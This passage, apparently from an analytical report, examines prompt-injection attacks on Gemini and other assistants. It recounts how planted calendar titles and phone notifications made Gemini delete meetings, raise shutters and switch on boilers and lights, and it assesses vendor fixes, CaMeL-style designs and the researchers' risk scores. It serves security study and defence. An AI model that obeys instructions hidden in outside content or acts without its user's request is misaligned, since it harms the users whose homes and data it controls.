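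The attack could only affect people who had connected their smart home to Gemini. Google now offers this connection only in the mobile app and only for personal accounts, so an invitation sent to someone's work account should not be able to raise the shutters at their home. Connecting a smart home gives Gemini access to every home and device on the person's Google Home account, including any added or shared with them later. Someone who only wants to control a lamp may therefore also give Gemini access to the heating in a parent's house that they help manage.

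Google questioned how easily a stranger could have delivered the invitations. Andy Wen, a senior director of security for Google Workspace, told Wired that the researchers had changed the default setting for who can add invitations to a calendar. The researchers replied that some of their 14 attacks had also worked through an email's subject line or a document's title. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the paper describes the home tests only with calendar invitations. Wen's account is also hard to reconcile with Oliveira's notice for Brown University users from the same year, which lists the most permissive setting as the default. Even if Wen is right, the tests show what Gemini did once the invitation was on the calendar, and an acquaintance could often add one under a stricter setting.

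### From the calendar agent to the home agent

In the home tests, the attacker's text arrived through the calendar agent, and the Google Home agent operated the device. The calendar agent could delete a meeting by itself but had no tool for raising a shutter.

Google's isolation rules kept each agent's context private and let only the orchestrator start agents. They did not stop the attack, because the orchestrator received the calendar agent's output and could start the home agent.

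The agents therefore never had to communicate directly. The weak point was the orchestrator, which needed the event titles to answer the user's question and the home agent to carry out other requests. Google could not have removed its access to either without making the assistant less useful.

Making the calendar agent read-only would have prevented the event deletion but not this attack, because an attacker could still have used the agent's output to raise the shutters. The damage an invitation can do therefore depends on all the apps the user has connected, though someone connecting a new lamp has little reason to think about who can send them invitations.

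### What could have followed

The tests showed that Gemini could operate each appliance, but the researchers only inferred the harm that might follow. Nobody broke into the apartment or photographed its residents, and the paper does not report how much energy the boiler used.

The researchers expect the boiler attack mainly to waste energy. The user can thank Gemini on their phone from anywhere, so the boiler might come on while they are at work or on holiday. The researchers estimate that the user might not find out for hours or days. The same applies to lights that come on in an empty home. In both cases the user would probably lose only a little money.

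The researchers treat switching off the lights, like switching on the boiler, as having a negligible effect on the user's physical environment. That seems fair for a living room with other lamps, but less so for an elderly person who lives alone. The researchers do not discuss falls, though switching off the lights could leave someone in the dark on a staircase.

The researchers consider the window test much more serious, because someone outside could photograph the residents or a burglar could climb in. The paper refers to windows, but Wired describes shutters rolling up. Google's list of devices that Gemini can control includes curtains, blinds and shutters, but not windows that open, so it seems likely that only the shutters moved. If so, a person in the street could have seen into the apartment, but a burglar would still have had to get past the glass.

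A burglar also could not choose when the shutters opened, because that depends on when the victim asks about their calendar and thanks the assistant. They would have to watch the building and hope that nobody was home at that moment. Timing would matter less to someone who wanted to frighten a former partner, since lights and heating that seem to operate themselves are disturbing at any hour. The paper does not discuss this use, though the researchers demonstrated everything it requires.

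### No test opened a lock

Nassi and his co-authors give unlocking doors as an example of what a burglar might want from the attack. They list locks among the devices the home agent can control. None of their tests unlocked a door, and Gemini may not have been able to.

Willison (2024) quoted Google's description of the smart home feature in *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android*, less than four months before the researchers reported their attacks. Google said Gemini could not perform "some actions" on security devices such as gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors, and instead gave the user a link to the Google Home app. Willison thought Google had considered prompt injection "at least a bit", and he expected security researchers to start testing the feature soon.

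Android Authority later reported that Gemini would open the Google Home app automatically for lock and camera features. According to Google's current help page, which is more explicit than the 2024 description, Gemini cannot unlock a door or perform any action on a security device that requires a PIN. Gemini can start a routine, a saved series of actions, but skips any action it does not support.

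These restrictions do not depend on Gemini recognising an attack, so they should be more reliable than a filter that looks for suspicious text. But "some actions" is vague, and the researchers do not report testing a lock, so their tests provide no evidence of how well the restriction worked in early 2025.

The restriction also protects only devices that Google classes as security devices. Google classes shutters, like curtains and blinds, as window coverings, which Gemini may open. This makes sense for shutters used for shade, but some people use theirs to keep out burglars.

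### Earlier attacks with physical effects

In October 2024, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania reported that they had made robots controlled by language models carry out harmful tasks by typing instructions designed to get past the models' safety rules. Wired reports that the researchers who ran the Gemini tests believe theirs was the first hack of a generative AI system to have physical consequences, but the robot attacks came earlier. In those attacks, the attacker gave the robot its instructions directly, so the Gemini tests may still have been the first in which text from an outsider made a consumer assistant operate devices in its user's home.

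The word "generative" also matters because researchers had already operated household devices and car features through older voice assistants. Those assistants matched spoken requests to a fixed set of commands, so an attacker needed a way to make the assistant detect one of those commands.

*Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (2025), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, describes spoken commands sent as ultrasound, which people cannot hear. The microphone distorts the signal in a way that recovers the spoken command, and the assistant obeys it. Yan and colleagues used this method to control several features inside an Audi. The attacker needs a suitable loudspeaker close enough for the microphone to pick up the signal.

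Another attack, from 2022, made Amazon's Echo speakers give themselves commands. According to *Truque obriga Alexa a se auto-hackear*, an article in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, the attacker connects to the speaker by Bluetooth and plays recorded commands through it. Alexa, the speaker's assistant, hears them and carries them out. The University of London researchers behind the attack reported that it could switch lights and appliances on or off and even unlock doors, which the Gemini tests did not do. Amazon released a fix, but the researchers thought it did not solve the problem.

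According to Superinteressante, a neighbour or someone outside the house could send the commands. BGR's *Can Your Amazon Alexa Devices Be Hacked?* (2026) reports that the 2022 attack required preparation and prior access to the device. Both can be true because Bluetooth can work through a wall once the attacker has paired with the speaker.

Other researchers targeted Alexa's add-ons, which Amazon calls skills. BGR describes a 2019 SR Labs study that found a malicious skill could trick users into revealing their passwords. In 2020, Check Point found a flaw that let an attacker install or remove skills if the user clicked a malicious link. Neither attack operated a household device in BGR's account, but the attacker didn't need to be near the speaker for either one.

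An attacker can send a calendar invitation from another country, without needing a loudspeaker, Bluetooth pairing or add-on. The result is less predictable, however, because a language model may or may not follow an instruction in an event title, whereas an older speaker that recognised a command to turn off the lights would normally obey it. Gemini accepted a command without establishing who had written it, a weakness similar to that of older assistants, which often did not check who was speaking.

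### Alexa+, Home Assistant and Apple

Almost all the evidence that prompt injection can operate household devices through a commercial assistant comes from attacks on Gemini by closely connected researchers. Or Yair, who co-wrote the Gemini study, works at SafeBreach, which reported in June 2026 that it had controlled home devices through Gemini again after Google's first fixes. Google acknowledged both sets of findings, so there is little reason to doubt that the attacks worked. The findings are much weaker evidence about other companies' assistants, which may have different tools and safeguards.

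A limited search found no published demonstration of this kind against Alexa+, Amazon's newer assistant based on generative AI. BGR reported in July 2026 that current Alexa devices had no widely known, unpatched flaws that would let an attacker take them over remotely. This is reassuring about the speakers, but BGR's examples involve tampering with hardware, playing sounds or abusing skills, not hiding instructions in an email or calendar event.

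Amazon is also giving Alexa+ access to more devices and services. Digital Trends' *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful* describes a new toolkit that lets manufacturers make all their devices' features available to the assistant. Supported brands include Yale Home, best known for locks, though the article does not specify whether Alexa+ can open them. Companies such as Lyft and Priceline will test connections to their services. If those services return text written by other people, Alexa+ will face the same basic problem as Gemini. The lack of a demonstration could mean that Amazon handles this problem better, or that fewer researchers have tested Alexa+.

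The same limited search found no demonstration against Home Assistant, open-source software that people run themselves to control devices from many manufacturers. Home Assistant's advisories from May and June 2026 include ordinary software flaws, such as one that revealed the state of an alarm panel's switches to anyone on the local network. Home Assistant users can choose which language model to connect, if any, so an attack that works on one person's system might fail on another's.

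Nassi and his co-authors discuss Apple only in their warning about automatic notification summaries. They did not test whether a prompt injection could make Apple's assistant operate a home device.

### Assistants in cars

Cars have many of the same controls as a smart home. *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* (Stappen, Turan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in-car assistants can already operate the climate control, windows and lighting. The paper, by researchers from BMW and the Technical University of Munich, gives examples from BMW, Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz, whose assistant uses Gemini. The attacks on Google's own app would not necessarily work in a Mercedes, because the carmaker decides which tools the model can use and what it reads.

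Stappen and colleagues developed a method for identifying possible attacks, but they did not attack a real car. In one example, an injected instruction runs the heating or air conditioning at full power to drain an electric car's battery. In another, the assistant falsely warns the driver that the engine is about to fail.

Attackers could also exploit messages between assistants, such as those an in-car assistant might exchange with a restaurant's booking agent. Google's protocol for these exchanges can verify who sent a message, but it leaves the receiving agent to check the content. If an attacker takes control of the booking agent, its messages will still come from a verified sender. Gemini's orchestrator had a similar problem, because the attacker's text reached it from Google's own calendar agent.

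User confirmation may also be less effective in a car. Stappen and colleagues argue that drivers have less attention to spare and may approve a request they would otherwise question. They cite research showing that drivers can take up to 27 seconds to regain their attention after using a voice system. Asking a driver for confirmation could therefore itself be dangerous.

The other evidence on cars doesn't come from road tests either. *Invisible Commands, Real Consequences* (2025), by the vehicle security company VicOne, describes an imagined scenario in which a driver asks an assistant to read out a message containing hidden instructions. Researchers at UC Santa Cruz (2026) have shown in research tests that misleading text in the surroundings can misdirect AI-driven robots.

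*Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025) reports an experiment on driving agents that ran on the language model Llama 3.1. The researchers planted one false note about the car in the memory of the agent that handles the driver's preferences. Across eight driving situations, the target speed fell from 80–90 km/h to 30–60 km/h, although the driver's requests had not changed. A separate safety check approved the new speeds because it only tested whether they were within the car's physical limits, not whether the driver wanted to go that slowly or whether 40 km/h would be dangerous in fast traffic. The researchers assumed that an attacker could already write to the agent's memory, so the experiment does not show that a message or invitation could have planted the note.

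## Fixes by the vendors and tests made after them

Google made most of the documented repairs, because researchers aimed most of these attacks at Gemini. Google's blog post *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (13 June 2025) describes the defences the company was building into the assistant. Google listed three defences it had deployed in a statement to Nassi and colleagues on 26 June: wider user confirmation, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. The researchers note that when they ran their attacks, Google's defences either did not work or were not yet in place.

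### What Google had deployed by June 2025

Asking users to confirm actions should prevent attacks from deleting calendar events or sending unwanted commands to devices. In Google's example, a user asks Gemini to delete everything on a Saturday, and Gemini lists the three events and asks before removing them. Google told the researchers that it now required approval for risky operations involving Workspace data, interactions between apps, or device control. This requirement should also cover the location attack, in which Gemini opened the phone's browser.

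Asking the user to confirm an action does not require Gemini to recognise an attack. However, it adds a step when the user wants the action, and people who see many of these requests may start approving them out of habit. Google wrote only that risky operations "may trigger" a request, so it is unclear which ones always do.

Miggo's calendar attack suggests that Google's fixes left gaps. Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026) reports that, according to Miggo's Liad Eliyahu, the attack worked despite the changes Google had made after the Gemini study. The attack created an event instead of deleting one, and Google may have considered this too harmless to need approval.

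The link defences mainly protect locations and other personal data. Gemini checks links against Google Safe Browsing, a service that identifies dangerous websites, and replaces suspicious ones with a short notice. It also blocks images from outside addresses, because an image request can carry data to whoever runs the server. Users lose some pictures and probably some legitimate links. These checks don't prevent attacks that delete a meeting or open a window, because neither needs a link. They may not stop a location attack either, since a web page can record a visitor's network address without containing anything dangerous.

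Classifiers could in principle prevent all three outcomes, because they aim to keep the attacker's text out of Gemini's context. They are separate models that examine emails, files and other content when the user asks Gemini about them. Gemini leaves out any item in which a classifier finds malicious instructions, and gives no answer if that excludes every item. A false alarm can therefore remove a genuine email from a summary, and someone who asks for a summary of an article about prompt injection might get nothing. Google did not publish a false-alarm rate.

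Google also trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of attacks and surrounded outside content with reminders to stick to the user's task. When a defence is triggered, Gemini shows the user a notice with a link to a help page. Such a notice is useful only if the defence has worked. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes an attack in which Manus, another company's agent, warned its user after the harmful code had run.

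Google said it had tested its fixes by rerunning the researchers' attacks along with many variations. It published no results, so outsiders could judge the fixes only by attacking Gemini again.

### How long the repairs took

Four of the findings have dates for both the report and the repair.

| Finding | Reported to Google | Repair | Longest it can have taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar invitations (Nassi and colleagues) | 22 February 2025 | Deployed by 26 June 2025 | 124 days |
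| Search history (Tenable) | 4 April 2025 | Google gave details of the fix on 25 July 2025 | 112 days |
| Browsing tool (Tenable) | 16 April 2025 | Fixed by 18 June 2025 | 63 days |
| Phone notifications (SafeBreach) | 17 August 2025 | Google confirmed the fix on 14 November 2025 | 89 days |

The search-history flaw may have become much less dangerous well before 25 July, because Google minimised the immediate risk by withdrawing the version of Gemini that had it. Tenable does not say when Google did this. Google was still working on the flaw on 10 July, and Tenable postponed publication several times at Google's request.

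Engineering work probably explains only part of these delays. Google took seven weeks to give the browsing flaw a severity rating, then fixed it within two weeks. Google paid Tenable a reward for the search-history finding six days after receiving the report, so it accepted early on that the problem was real.

Google makes these fixes on its own servers, so they reach everyone without an app update. But users can't protect themselves by updating early, and while a flaw is secret they don't know they might want to disconnect an app. Google was not unusually slow, at least compared with xAI, which had not acted on the Grok flaw about two months after researchers reported it.

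### Phone notifications and a second round of fixes

Less than two months after Google's statement, Or Yair of SafeBreach reported a way around the new defences. This time the attacker sent the text in a message through a service such as WhatsApp, Slack or SMS, and the phone displayed the message as a notification. When the user asked Gemini's voice assistant to read their notifications, the text entered Gemini's context.

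Yair first tried the delayed trigger from the calendar attacks, and Gemini refused every time. These refusals are the best public evidence that Google's first fixes worked, although SafeBreach does not give the number of attempts. Yair then developed a new technique that could get users to approve an action without knowing it.

Gemini again operated connected windows, a boiler and lights. It also opened web pages, which could reveal the phone's approximate location. For the first time in these researchers' tests, Gemini saved a false fact about the user in its long-term memory and scheduled a daily task that read the user's recent messages. SafeBreach does not mention deleted calendar events among the outcomes.

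The attack worked only on Android, because Gemini cannot read notifications on iPhones or on the web. Calendar settings offered no protection. According to The Hacker News, users could prevent the attack only by stopping Gemini from reading notifications, either in its list of connected apps or through an Android permission.

SafeBreach's evidence has the same limits as the 2025 study's. It consists of a written account and videos, with no success rate. The researchers had changed the test phone's network settings for a video in which Gemini started a Zoom call, so the video does not show a complete attack on an ordinary phone. But Google did acknowledge the flaws.

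SafeBreach published the details on 3 June 2026, more than six months after Google confirmed the fix. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* and SafeBreach both attribute the fix to an improved content classifier, and neither mentions a change to user confirmation. If Google left confirmation unchanged, protection against this attack now depends on the classifier recognising the attacker's text. The main advantage of confirmation was that it worked even when the attacker's text went unrecognised.

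### One deleted meeting and one opened window

Nassi and colleagues had proposed a longer list of defences in 2025. Two of their attacks make good test cases for these defences. In both, the user asks Gemini about the week's events, and the list includes an event title written by the attacker. After the user thanks Gemini, it deletes a meeting in one attack and opens a window in the user's home in the other.

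**Isolating agents.** The researchers consider keeping each agent's context private a defence against the window attack but not against the meeting deletion, because the deletion involves only one agent. Its value is doubtful even against the window attack, because Gemini already had this kind of isolation when that attack succeeded.

**Limiting chained actions.** After an agent's first tool call in a turn, the user must approve any further ones, and only the orchestrator may start other agents. This is the only preventive defence that the researchers credit with stopping the deletion. It would catch an assistant that listed the week's events and deleted one in the same turn. In the test, however, Gemini deleted the meeting a turn later, because the researchers used a delayed trigger to get around Google's existing block on injected text immediately starting an unrelated agent. A limit that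 resets each turn could miss both that deletion and the window attack. To stop either, the limit would have to apply across the whole conversation.

**Confirmation after the assistant reads outside data.** Once a stranger's text may be in the context, the assistant asks before it acts. The researchers list this as a fix for the window attack but not for the meeting attack, which seems too cautious. Someone who has only said "thank you" would be surprised to be asked about deleting their dentist appointment, and would probably refuse. Confirmation could therefore prevent both attacks, provided that the system remembers across turns that it has read outside text. A considerable drawback is that someone who starts the day by asking about their calendar might then have to approve every other request in that conversation.

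One defense is to compare what the assistant would do with and without outside data, such as calendar entries, and ask the user if the results differ. Without the attacker's title, Gemini gives a polite answer to "thank you" and leaves the window shut, so the comparison would reveal the attack. It should also reveal the deletion attack, though the researchers do not list it as a defense against that. Many legitimate requests would also produce different results, since an assistant cannot move an appointment it has not read about. The method also runs the model twice, which takes more time and money.

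With **a countdown**, the assistant announces what it is about to do and shows a cancel button. The user could stop it from deleting a meeting or opening a window if they were looking at the screen, but not if they were driving or had put the phone away. The researchers recommend a countdown only as a last resort, because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack.

With an undo button, the assistant reports what it has done and offers to reverse it. The user could fully restore a deleted meeting if they noticed before it was due to start. They could also close a window the assistant had opened, but that would not remove a burglar who had already entered or delete a photograph taken from the street.

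The researchers also suggest fixed rules that look for signs of an attack, such as an attempt to call an agent from inside an event title. These rules are predictable and take little computing power, but an attacker who learns them can reword the title. Users can help by disconnecting apps that Gemini doesn't need, which Captain also advises. The researchers are right not to rely on users for this, since few people know what each permission allows.

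Asking the user to confirm before the assistant deletes a meeting or opens a window is the most practical protection, and Google adopted a version of it. The notification attack later bypassed that version. Some researchers see this as a reason to keep adding and improving defences, while others see it as a sign that the assistants' design is wrong.

### The case for layers

In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) describes indirect prompt injection as a continuing problem, not one "you 'solve' and move on" from. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, then generates variants of them to retrain its classifiers and Gemini. It can update fixed rules, such as those on which tool calls may follow one another, faster than it can retrain a model. It measures a new defence's effect by simulating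 attacks on apps such as Gmail and Docs with the defence on and then off.

There is a reasonable case that the fixes work. The original delayed trigger stopped working, and attackers now have to find a new method, which may work for only a few months. Some limits, such as the rule that Gemini cannot unlock a door, hold even when an injection succeeds. Nassi and colleagues estimated that their combined defences would greatly reduce the risk.

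The researchers assumed, though, that an attacker would need expert knowledge and months of preparation to get past those defences. Yair got past Google's in weeks by trial and error. This suggests that the researchers were too optimistic, although Google had not deployed exactly the defences they had proposed and Yair already knew Gemini unusually well. In August 2026, Zenity's researchers presented further successful attacks on Gemini, this time in Chrome.

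Google's measurements are hard to assess because Gavish gives no success rates. Google keeps some of its generated attacks out of training and uses them for testing, which is good practice. But the same process generates both the test and training attacks, so a good score mainly shows that a defence handles variants of known attacks. It is weaker evidence that the defence would stop a new technique, as Yair's was.

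Collecting more examples may not help either. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. This is a reason to ask how varied Google's training examples are, though it does not show that Google's training backfired.

### The case against one model reading everything

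SafeBreach draws a different lesson from the notification attack, arguing that an attacker only has to look legitimate enough as long as a single "magic box" handles both instructions and outside content. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise concludes that labels and warnings in the context are useful but do not create a firm security boundary.

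Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn this into a mathematical argument. A language model converts every word into a list of numbers, and it uses the same conversion for the developer's instructions and a stranger's email. Suppose that someone sees only the resulting numbers and has to guess whether they came from a trusted or an untrusted source, with both equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

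½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of numbers are. It runs from 0, when they are distributed identically, to 1, when they never overlap. At 0.98, even the best possible guesser is wrong 1% of the time.

Instructions and emails clearly overlap in their individual words, since both contain words like "you" and "write". The researchers assume, without proving it, that the two also overlap in the model's later processing, which takes the surrounding text into account. The assumption is plausible because Ye and his co-authors found that tool output written like a user's request registered inside models mostly as the user's.

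The researchers add that untrusted text feeds into the calculation that determines the model's tool calls, and that finite training cannot cover the unlimited ways to encode a message. They conclude that no defence inside such a model can guarantee that its decisions depend only on the text's meaning and not on how it is encoded.

A model could satisfy that guarantee and still delete the meeting, because the guarantee would hold even if the model obeyed every instruction in an event title, however it was encoded. The proof also does not show how often attacks succeed, so a model could fall short of the guarantee and still resist nearly all of them.

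Many users may accept a rare failure that makes them lose one meeting. Rare failures are less acceptable when an attacker targets a particular person, because the attacker can keep sending invitations. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 63%. A low failure rate therefore protects people much less against a determined former partner than against a spammer, though filters and limits on repeated invitations could help.

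Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to buffer overflows, in which data that an attacker writes to a computer's memory runs as code. Engineers took about three decades to contain that problem with combined defences. The comparison gives some support to both sides, since layered defences provided most of the protection for years, but the more durable remedies included hardware that blocks data from running as code and programming languages that prevent the error.

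### Separating instructions from data by design

The impossibility result does not apply to systems that enforce the separation by other means, such as a program outside the model that decides which tool calls to allow. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, works in this way. It develops an earlier proposal by Willison to divide the assistant between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes how it works:

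1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no outside text, and writes a short program listing the steps.
2. A custom interpreter, which is not a language model, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads emails or event titles when a step requires it. Its answer can fill in a value but cannot add a step.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against fixed rules and allows or refuses the call.

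If the user asks what is on their calendar this week, the program lists the events and summarises them. It contains no step that deletes a meeting or opens a window, so the attacker's event title cannot cause either action, though it could still make the summary wrong. A delayed trigger would also fail, as long as the planning model never reads the assistant's earlier replies, which may repeat the title.

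Assistants with several agents need more than this. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues built a system with an orchestrator and two other agents, and protected each one separately with CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie, a colleague, but an instruction planted in the applicant database made it email the summary to an outside address as well. The orchestrator treated the database text as data but included it in its request to the agent that sends messages, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions. Gemini's orchestrator had a similar weakness in 2025.

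The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions and may not contain anything that came from a tool. The other carries data, which the receiving agent's planning model never sees. On a benchmark that included email, calendar and file agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, averaged across five models. This fell to 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and to zero with multi-CaMeL. One of the models, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack without either protection, so the benchmark was not especially demanding. Multi-CaMeL's design is stronger evidence for it than these results, because it prevents outside text from adding steps whether or not a model recognises an attack.

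Outside text can still influence a choice already in the plan. If a user asks the assistant to turn off the heating when they have no meetings on Friday, a stranger could keep the heating on by adding a fake meeting. A CaMeL system can have rules about which data may go where, but the researchers tested theirs without any such rules.

The protection also makes assistants less capable. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, multi-CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by about 25 percentage points on average, and by about 14 points for the two strongest models. Most of the loss came from CaMeL itself rather than the extra channel. The planning model must write its program before seeing any results, so it cannot easily change its plan when a tool returns something unexpected. The loss may shrink as models improve, since it was smaller for the strongest ones.

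Other researchers are trying to build the separation into the model. *ResumeShield* (2026) reviews several of these methods, including special markers that only the developer can use and numerical tags that give each piece of text a level of authority. These methods would disrupt an assistant's work less than a fixed plan does. But Pant and colleagues' argument still applies where the model is only trained to follow a marker or tag, because nothing forces it to do so.

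Neither of Google's two posts describes a CaMeL-style planner in Gemini. Such a planner would suit questions about a calendar, where the user's request already determines the steps. It would be much less suited to the request in Rousseau's test of Comet, where the steps depended on the content of the emails.

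## How severe each attack was judged to be

The most detailed severity ratings for these attacks come from the researchers who carried them out. Nassi and colleagues scored all 14 scenarios in the Gemini study with a method they adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for assessing how hackers might attack a car. They rated how much harm each attack could do and how easy it would be, then used a table to combine the two ratings into a risk level. They rated deleting a meeting as a medium risk, locating a phone as high and opening a window as critical.

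### How the scoring works

An attack's impact score is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy ratings. An attack that exposes the user's passwords is therefore critical even if they lose no money.

| Rating | Financial | Operational | Safety | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No loss | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Minor | Under $100 | Easy to reverse | Slight effect on mental health | Non-sensitive data, such as photos already on social media |
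| Moderate | Under $1,000 | Takes some effort to reverse | Significant effect on mental health, or negligible effect on the home | The user's town or neighbourhood |
| Severe | Under $10,000 | Takes significant effort to reverse | Effect on the home that could lead to further harm | Important information, such as calendar events |
| Critical | Over $10,000 | Loss of a capability, such as access to an account | Danger to life | Emails, passwords or live recording of the user |

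The likelihood score is based on how the car standard measures feasibility. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* describes the standard's four levels of feasibility, from "very low" for attacks that take very high effort to "high" for those that take little. One way to measure effort uses five factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment. Nassi and his co-authors kept these five and added a sixth, how much the victim has to do. They gave each factor 0 to 3 points, with more points for an easier attack, and averaged them to get the likelihood score.

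Nearly all the Gemini attacks received the same ratings:

- **Equipment:** 3, because an ordinary laptop is enough.
- **Expertise:** 2, for the skills of a computing graduate.
- **Window of opportunity:** 3, because the attacker can act at any time.
- **Knowledge:** 2, because the attacker has to know the victim's email address.
- **Preparation time:** 3, for less than a day.
- **User interaction:** 2, because the victim only has to make a common request.

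The average is

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5.

An average score of 2.4 or higher is "very likely". The lower bands start at 1.8 ("likely"), 1.2 ("moderately likely") and 0.6 ("unlikely"), and anything below 0.6 is "very unlikely". All of the 14 scenarios except phishing were "very likely". Phishing scored no points for user interaction, because the victim would have to type in their details, and its average of 2.17 made it "likely".

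This matrix then gives the overall risk:

| Likelihood | Negligible impact | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| Likely | Low | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| Moderately likely | Very low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very unlikely | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

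Small disagreements about likelihood would change few of the severity scores. If an assessor took one point off for likelihood, the average would fall to 2.33 and the attacks would be rated "likely". The window attack would drop from critical to very high, but the scores for the deleted meeting, the location, the boiler and the lights would stay the same. The assessor would have to take off five points before the location attack fell from high to medium.

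### Why the window attack scored highest

Since these attacks all have the same likelihood, only their impact separates them.

| Outcome | Financial | Operational | Safety | Privacy | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event deleted | Negligible | Minor | Negligible | Negligible | Medium |
| Phone located | Negligible | Minor | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Boiler switched on | Minor | Minor | Moderate | Negligible | High |
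| Lights switched on or off | Minor | Minor | Moderate | Negligible | High |
| Window opened | Negligible | Minor | Severe | Critical | Critical |

The window attack received the top overall risk score, critical, because someone outside could photograph the residents in their home, which made the privacy rating critical. The possibility of a burglary made the safety rating severe, which by itself would have produced a very high risk. The overall risk would therefore still be critical if the attack opened only the shutters.

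The researchers were inconsistent about which consequences they counted. For the safety rating, they considered that a burglar might get in, but they rated the financial loss as negligible, apparently without counting what the burglar might steal. On their scale, a burglary that cost the user more than $10,000 would be critical.

The researchers rated the location attack mainly on the fact that it exposed a town or neighbourhood. They considered what a burglar might do with an open window, but not what a violent former partner might do with a location, which could have justified a critical safety rating. Deleting a meeting was rated minor, but it could matter far more if the meeting was a court hearing. The order of the scores is sensible for a typical user, but the gap between the location and window attacks partly reflects which later harms the researchers chose to count.

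### Where the 73% figure comes from

Nassi and colleagues report in the paper's abstract and on the study's website that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. The paper's text, however, lists four critical risks, two very high and four high, which is 10 out of 14, or 71%.

The 73% figure probably counts streaming video of the user twice, because the results table has one row for an attack through an invitation and another for an attack through an email. That gives 11 out of 15. The summary of a talk that Nassi and colleagues gave at the CODE BLUE 2025 conference also mentions 15 exploits. Leaving out the three scenarios that the researchers did not run themselves, including a worm they never built, also happens to give 73% (8 out of 11), so the headline figure doesn't depend on those scenarios.

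The table also appears to have a mistake in the row for downloading a file to the user's phone. It lists the safety impact as moderate and the overall impact as minor, but the overall impact should be the worst of the four ratings. If the safety rating is right, the risk should be high instead of medium, and the headline figure should be 12 out of 15, or 80%. But the safety rating may be the mistake, because the paper does not explain how a download would distress the user or affect their home.

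The effect of disinformation on the user's mental health is also rated differently in the text (minor) and the table (negligible). Using the text's rating would raise the risk from low to medium but would not change the headline finding.

A bigger limitation than these slips is that the percentage is a share of the researchers' own list, so it depends on how they divided the attacks. If they had counted the window, boiler and lights as a single attack on a smart home, the share would have been 8 out of 12, or 67%. The percentage also doesn't measure the chance that a particular Gemini user would come to harm.

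### How much risk would remain after defences

The researchers then estimated the residual risk, assuming that an assistant had five of the defences they proposed. They left the impact scores unchanged and reassessed only the likelihood. In their view, an attacker would now need a cluster of processors, doctoral-level skills in AI, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months to prepare. The attacker could still act at any time and rely on a common request from the victim. The new average is

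(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 1.17.

This is just below 1.2, so the attacks become "unlikely". The window attack falls from critical to medium; the location, boiler and light attacks fall from high to low; and the event deletion falls from medium to very low.

If any of the six factors scored one point higher, the average would rise to 1.33 and the attacks would be rated "moderately likely". The window attack would then be rated high risk again, and the location attack medium risk.

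A different definition of preparation time could easily add that point. The paper gives 1 point for preparation of less than a month and 0 for less than a year. *TARA Framework*, an online calculator based on the study, gives 1 point for one to six months. On that scale, "several months" would probably earn the point and put the window attack back in the high category.

The researchers also gave every type of attack the same six ratings, even though the defences do not all apply to every type. Only the limit on chained actions applies to the event-deletion attack, and it is hard to see why an attacker would need a cluster of processors to get past that limit.

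The residual scores are a forecast of how hard it would be to attack an assistant with the five defences. The researchers did not build such an assistant and attack it.

### Does the notification attack disprove the forecast?

The closest thing to a test of the forecast came in August 2025, when Or Yair, who co-wrote the study, got past Google's new defences with text in a phone notification. He did not need most of what the forecast assumed. The Hacker News reports that he used black-box testing, observing how Gemini responded without seeing its internal design. SafeBreach describes a process of trial and error and does not mention specialised hardware.

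The preparation time is less clear. Yair reported the attack 52 days after Google said its fixes were in place, but he may have started earlier, since Google had deployed some of them before then. Paganini (2026), in *Fake Context Alignment*, writes that he "spent months" on it. The study's scale gives 0 points for any preparation time between a month and a year, so this part of the forecast may have been right.

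A rough recalculation shows how much the other factors matter. Suppose Yair gets 3 points for equipment, 1 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for knowledge, none for time and 2 for user interaction. The average is 1.83, which counts as "likely" and makes a window attack a very high risk. An assessor who thought the required interaction was less common and gave it only 1 point would get 1.67 and a high risk. Both ratings are above the medium risk the researchers predicted.

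The result shows that an attacker does not necessarily need a cluster of processors and inside knowledge to get past an assistant with several layers of defence. It does not directly disprove the forecast, because Google's defences were not exactly the ones the researchers scored. SafeBreach says Google had blocked the chaining of tools, but neither company describes Gemini comparing its behaviour with and without outside data, a check that might have caught Yair's attack.

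Preparation time is also a poor guide once someone has developed an attack. The first attacker may need months, but until the company fixes the flaw, anyone who obtains a working version could reuse it the same day.

### Ratings from Tenable and Google

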